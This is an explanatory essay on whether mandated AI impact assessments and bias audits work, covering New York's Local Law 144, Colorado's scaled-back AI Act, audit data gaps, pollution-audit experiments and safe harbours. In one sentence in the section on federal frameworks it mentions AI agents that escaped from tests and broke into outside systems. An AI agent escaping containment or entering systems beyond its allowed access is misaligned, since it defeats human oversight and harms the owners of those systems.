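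The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two employers with the same software can therefore have different duties, and each decides for itself whether the law applies. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said it did not apply to them. The study's title refers to the fact that outsiders can count the employers that complied but can't tell how many others were required to.

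Agents could widen the gap. The city's rules concern a "simplified output", such as a score or a ranking, but an agent like the lender's risk agent writes prose. An employer whose agent left half of a candidate's experience out of a summary could argue that the rules never required an audit.

Some employers had audits done but did not publish them. For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts and practitioners working with the law. According to *Null Compliance*, several auditors in those interviews had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Withholding the results is bad for candidates, but these cases support the first premise because the employers did look for risks. Nobody knows how many such audits exist.

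### Whether a regulator can tell

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In December 2025 the state comptroller called its enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had reviewed 32 companies' audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff reviewed the same group and found at least 17 potential problems. When the staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, three-quarters never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer. Their firm sells bias audits and would gain from stricter enforcement, but DLA Piper, which advises employers, gives a similar account.

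The comparison weakens the second premise less than it seems to. The comptroller's staff found 17 potential problems, so the signs were visible to a careful reader. The department didn't use its workbook for such reviews or consult the city's technology office, though it could have done both.

Omissions from an audit are harder to spot. For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024. Some used invented test data, and in at least one, the auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random number function, so a ratio calculated from those scores does not describe the hiring tool.

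In 83% of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was missing. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much this could matter. If s of a group's n known applicants were selected, and x applicants have no recorded group, the group's true selection rate lies between

s / (n + x) and (s + x) / (n + x)

The lower limit applies if all the unknown applicants belong to the group and were rejected, and the upper limit applies if they all belong to it and were selected. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, and another 50 applicants did not give their sex. The reported ratio is 0.80, but the women's true rate could be anywhere from 27% to 60%. If the men's rate stays at 50%, the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.53 to 1.20.

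On this calculation, 70% of the reported ratios could really be below 0.80. That is a worst case, since the unknown applicants won't all belong to one group. If they have the same mix of groups as the known applicants, the figure falls to 28%, which is still too high for a regulator to rely on the published ratios.

The law also lets auditors pool data from several employers and jobs. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women for warehouse jobs, and the reverse for office jobs. The ratio of the lower selection rate to the higher is 0.60 in each job, with women selected less often in one and men in the other, but the pooled ratio is 1. *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026) reports on a Stanford study of tools that can pass bias audits while discriminating by race and role.

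Without a standard for audits, a regulator will struggle to reject a bad one. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that New York's rules let the auditor decide how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Gardhouse and colleagues expect agents to make oversight even harder, because overseeing them takes deep technical expertise that governments struggle to pay for.

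An outsider can sometimes recognise an inadequate search for risks without much technical skill. In 2020 the Court of Appeal in London found that South Wales Police's data protection impact assessment for its facial recognition cameras was deficient because the force had wrongly assumed that the cameras did not infringe people's right to privacy. The court also found that the force had never properly checked whether the software was biased by race or sex. The first error was easy to see in the written assessment, but nobody examined the assessment until there was a lawsuit.

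Enforcement in New York may now improve. The department fully accepted 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations and partly accepted another. It declined to study why so few people complain, look for violators without first receiving a complaint, or investigate all the potential violations the comptroller had found. The city has since appointed a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), an enforcement forecast by the law firm WilmerHale, describes a larger budget, more staff, a new research division and an early focus on algorithmic decisions, and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. It does not report how many penalties the city has imposed.

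### Whether the findings change anything

An employer can comply fully with Local Law 144 while using a tool that selects women at half the rate of men. Groves and colleagues stress that the law sets no minimum ratio and does not require an employer to repair a biased tool or stop using it. Its drafters expected publicity to push employers to do so, because candidates would avoid those whose tools had poor results. But the students, whom the researchers had trained for the search, often found nothing after clicking through 17 pages or more, and a candidate with 30 applications to write is unlikely to do better.

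Much of the difference between the published results comes from whether they count ratios or audits. In *Null Compliance*, only nine of 386 ratios were below 0.80, whereas Gerchick and colleagues found at least one such ratio in 53% of audits. An audit that covers two sexes, seven racial groups and their 14 combinations reports 23 ratios, and a single one below 0.80 puts the whole audit in the 53%. Neither figure shows whether the tools became fairer. Gerchick and colleagues found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, and some of the successors appeared to reuse data from the same period.

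The law changed some employers' behaviour. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that some avoided the tools altogether, even without enforcement. One employer told the *Null Compliance* researchers that it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York. Whether candidates benefited depends on how fairly people made those decisions instead, which the law does not require employers to audit.

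Environmental law offers a much longer record. Since 1970, US law has required federal agencies to assess the environmental impact of major projects. The Supreme Court held in 1989 that this law prohibits "uninformed" decisions but not "unwise" ones, so an agency may describe the damage accurately and still go ahead with the project. Stephen Jay and colleagues concluded in a 2007 review that environmental impact assessment had relatively limited influence on development decisions.

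The most encouraging evidence comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there chose and paid their own auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. In a two-year experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a central fund and had other staff repeat a sample of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to wrongly report a factory as compliant, and the factories reduced their pollution.

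Gujarat had a legal limit on emissions and auditors who did not depend on the factory for their fee, while New York has no equivalent limit and lets employers choose and pay their auditors. Smoke is easier to measure than discrimination, so the effect might be smaller for hiring tools. But the experiment shows that the same kind of paperwork can be nearly worthless or quite effective, depending on who pays for it and what happens after a bad result.

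### The dispute over mandatory assessments

When Colorado's legislature dropped the duty to conduct assessments in 2026, it had better evidence of their costs than of their benefits. Governor Jared Polis had signed the original law in 2024 with reservations, warning of a "complex compliance regime" for companies that develop or use AI. He also objected that the law regulated the results of AI systems regardless of intent. Goodwin attributes the new law to concerns about overregulation and the recommendations of a bipartisan committee, and notes that companies now have more freedom in managing risk.

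The cost objection is strongest for small firms, because much of the work is the same however many people a system assesses. If an assessment takes 200 hours, that is one minute for each of the hypothetical lender's 12,000 applications a year, but an hour each for an employer with 200 applicants. This supports giving small users a lighter duty, or having providers do the work common to all users once, but it doesn't support exempting a bank that refuses thousands of people.

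In *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), the privacy organisation EPIC objects to nearly all of Colorado's cuts to the Act, which removed the duty of care to avoid algorithmic discrimination, the risk management programmes, the impact assessments and the reports to the attorney general. EPIC also complains that many likely users of the technology are exempt and that people cannot sue under the Act. The complaint about exemptions is too broad for lending, since banks and credit unions are no longer exempt. The complaint about lawsuits is stronger, because only the attorney general can enforce the Act and New York's experience suggests that a single office can miss violations. Applicants in Colorado can still sue under ordinary discrimination laws, but they cannot use the Act to sue a lender that fails to send them a notice it requires.

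US bank supervisors prefer general principles, and they left agents out of this year's guidance on models because the technology is changing fast. Local Law 144 supports their caution, since its rules about scores and rankings already fit agents badly. But principles suit banks better than most firms, because examiners visit banks and can ask how the bank applied a principle, while a department that waits for complaints can review only the document.

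*Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans with Comprehensive Framework* (Illinois Attorney General, 2026) summarises a letter that 26 state attorneys general sent to Congress in September, after AI agents had escaped from tests and broken into outside systems. They asked for federal oversight of safety testing, government-led investigations of incidents with public findings, and a guarantee that federal law would not override state law. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) contrasts this with the bank supervisors' approach. The contrast is slightly overstated, because the letter is mainly about companies that develop AI, while the supervisors' guidance is about banks that use models. Even if Congress enacted every request in the letter, lenders could still have no duty to count their wrongful refusals.

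### A written risk as evidence in court

In its entry, the lender states that it wrongly refused 100 people in October, 70 of them women. A lawyer for any of those women could use the entry as evidence against the lender. Firms know this, so they have a reason to look less carefully for such errors, describe them vaguely or keep the findings to themselves.

New York's law makes the problem easy to calculate. Withholding an audit is cheaper for the employer if

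pF < qL

where p is the chance of a fine for not posting, F is the fine, q is the added chance of a discrimination lawsuit if the employer posts a bad ratio, and L is the cost of that lawsuit. At $1,500 a day, the fine for a single violation comes to at most $547,500 a year. Suppose p and q are both 2% and a lawsuit would cost $5 million. The employer can expect to lose $10,950 by hiding the audit and $100,000 by posting it. *Null Compliance* suggests that lawyers may give clients this kind of advice, and notes that no federal body had offered employers protection for audits they published under a local law.

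The calculation leaves out the risk of not knowing. Ignorance is no defence against a disparate-impact claim, and a lender that never checks for disparities keeps adding to the number of people who could sue. This gives lenders a reason to look for disparities and fix them, but less reason to publish what they find.

The federal retreat from disparate-impact enforcement also matters here. With less threat of prosecution, an employer can more safely record a bad ratio but has less reason to act on it. Burrows (2026), who chaired the federal employment commission before it turned away from disparate-impact cases, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that traditional civil rights law is one of the few tools for holding automated hiring to account.

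**Safe harbours** lower q by protecting firms that search for problems and correct what they find. US credit law already has a small one in Regulation B, which generally lets a lender that voluntarily tests itself for discrimination keep the results out of lawsuits and examinations if it corrects any likely violation. The protection covers tests that create new information, which would probably include the invented lender's paired tests with altered payslips. It does not cover analysis of existing loan files, such as the lender's count of October's mistakes. It also excludes data collection that the law requires, so making these tests compulsory could remove the protection that encourages lenders to run them.

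A safe harbour disadvantages the people whom the system harmed, because they may lose the best evidence of what happened to them. A firm could also run a superficial test just to gain the protection. Colorado's first law let deployers show reasonable care by following a recognised risk management framework. The new one instead gives companies 60 days to correct a violation after the attorney general notifies them, unless they acted knowingly or repeatedly. This encourages companies to fix violations, but they can wait for the notice before they start looking for them.

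With **confidential filing**, the firm sends its full record to a regulator and the public sees little or nothing. Firms can then be franker, especially about security weaknesses attackers could use, but applicants must trust that the regulator reads the file. New York's department drew the 32 companies in its review from lists that outside researchers had published, so without public audits it might have reviewed even fewer. A regulator could publish the number of people affected and the corrections made while keeping the technical details private. A court might still be able to order the firm to produce the full record.

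The law firm DLA Piper suggests that employers consider having outside counsel review their bias audits under legal privilege, which protects confidential communications with a lawyer. Privilege doesn't cover the underlying facts, so the 100 refusals would still be open to discovery. If the lawyers restrict circulation to preserve privilege, the findings may also not reach the engineers who need them.

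Independent audits are mainly meant to make the record trustworthy, and in New York they fell short of that. Groves and colleagues found wide disagreement about who counts as a legitimate auditor, and auditors struggled to get data from employers and software companies. The Gujarat experiment suggests a better design, in which a regulator assigns the auditor, a common fund pays the fee and someone else repeats part of the work. Firms would have to pay into that fund and let outsiders see applicants' files and trade secrets. A small lender might reasonably find this excessive for every agent it uses, but much less so for one that refuses loans without human approval.
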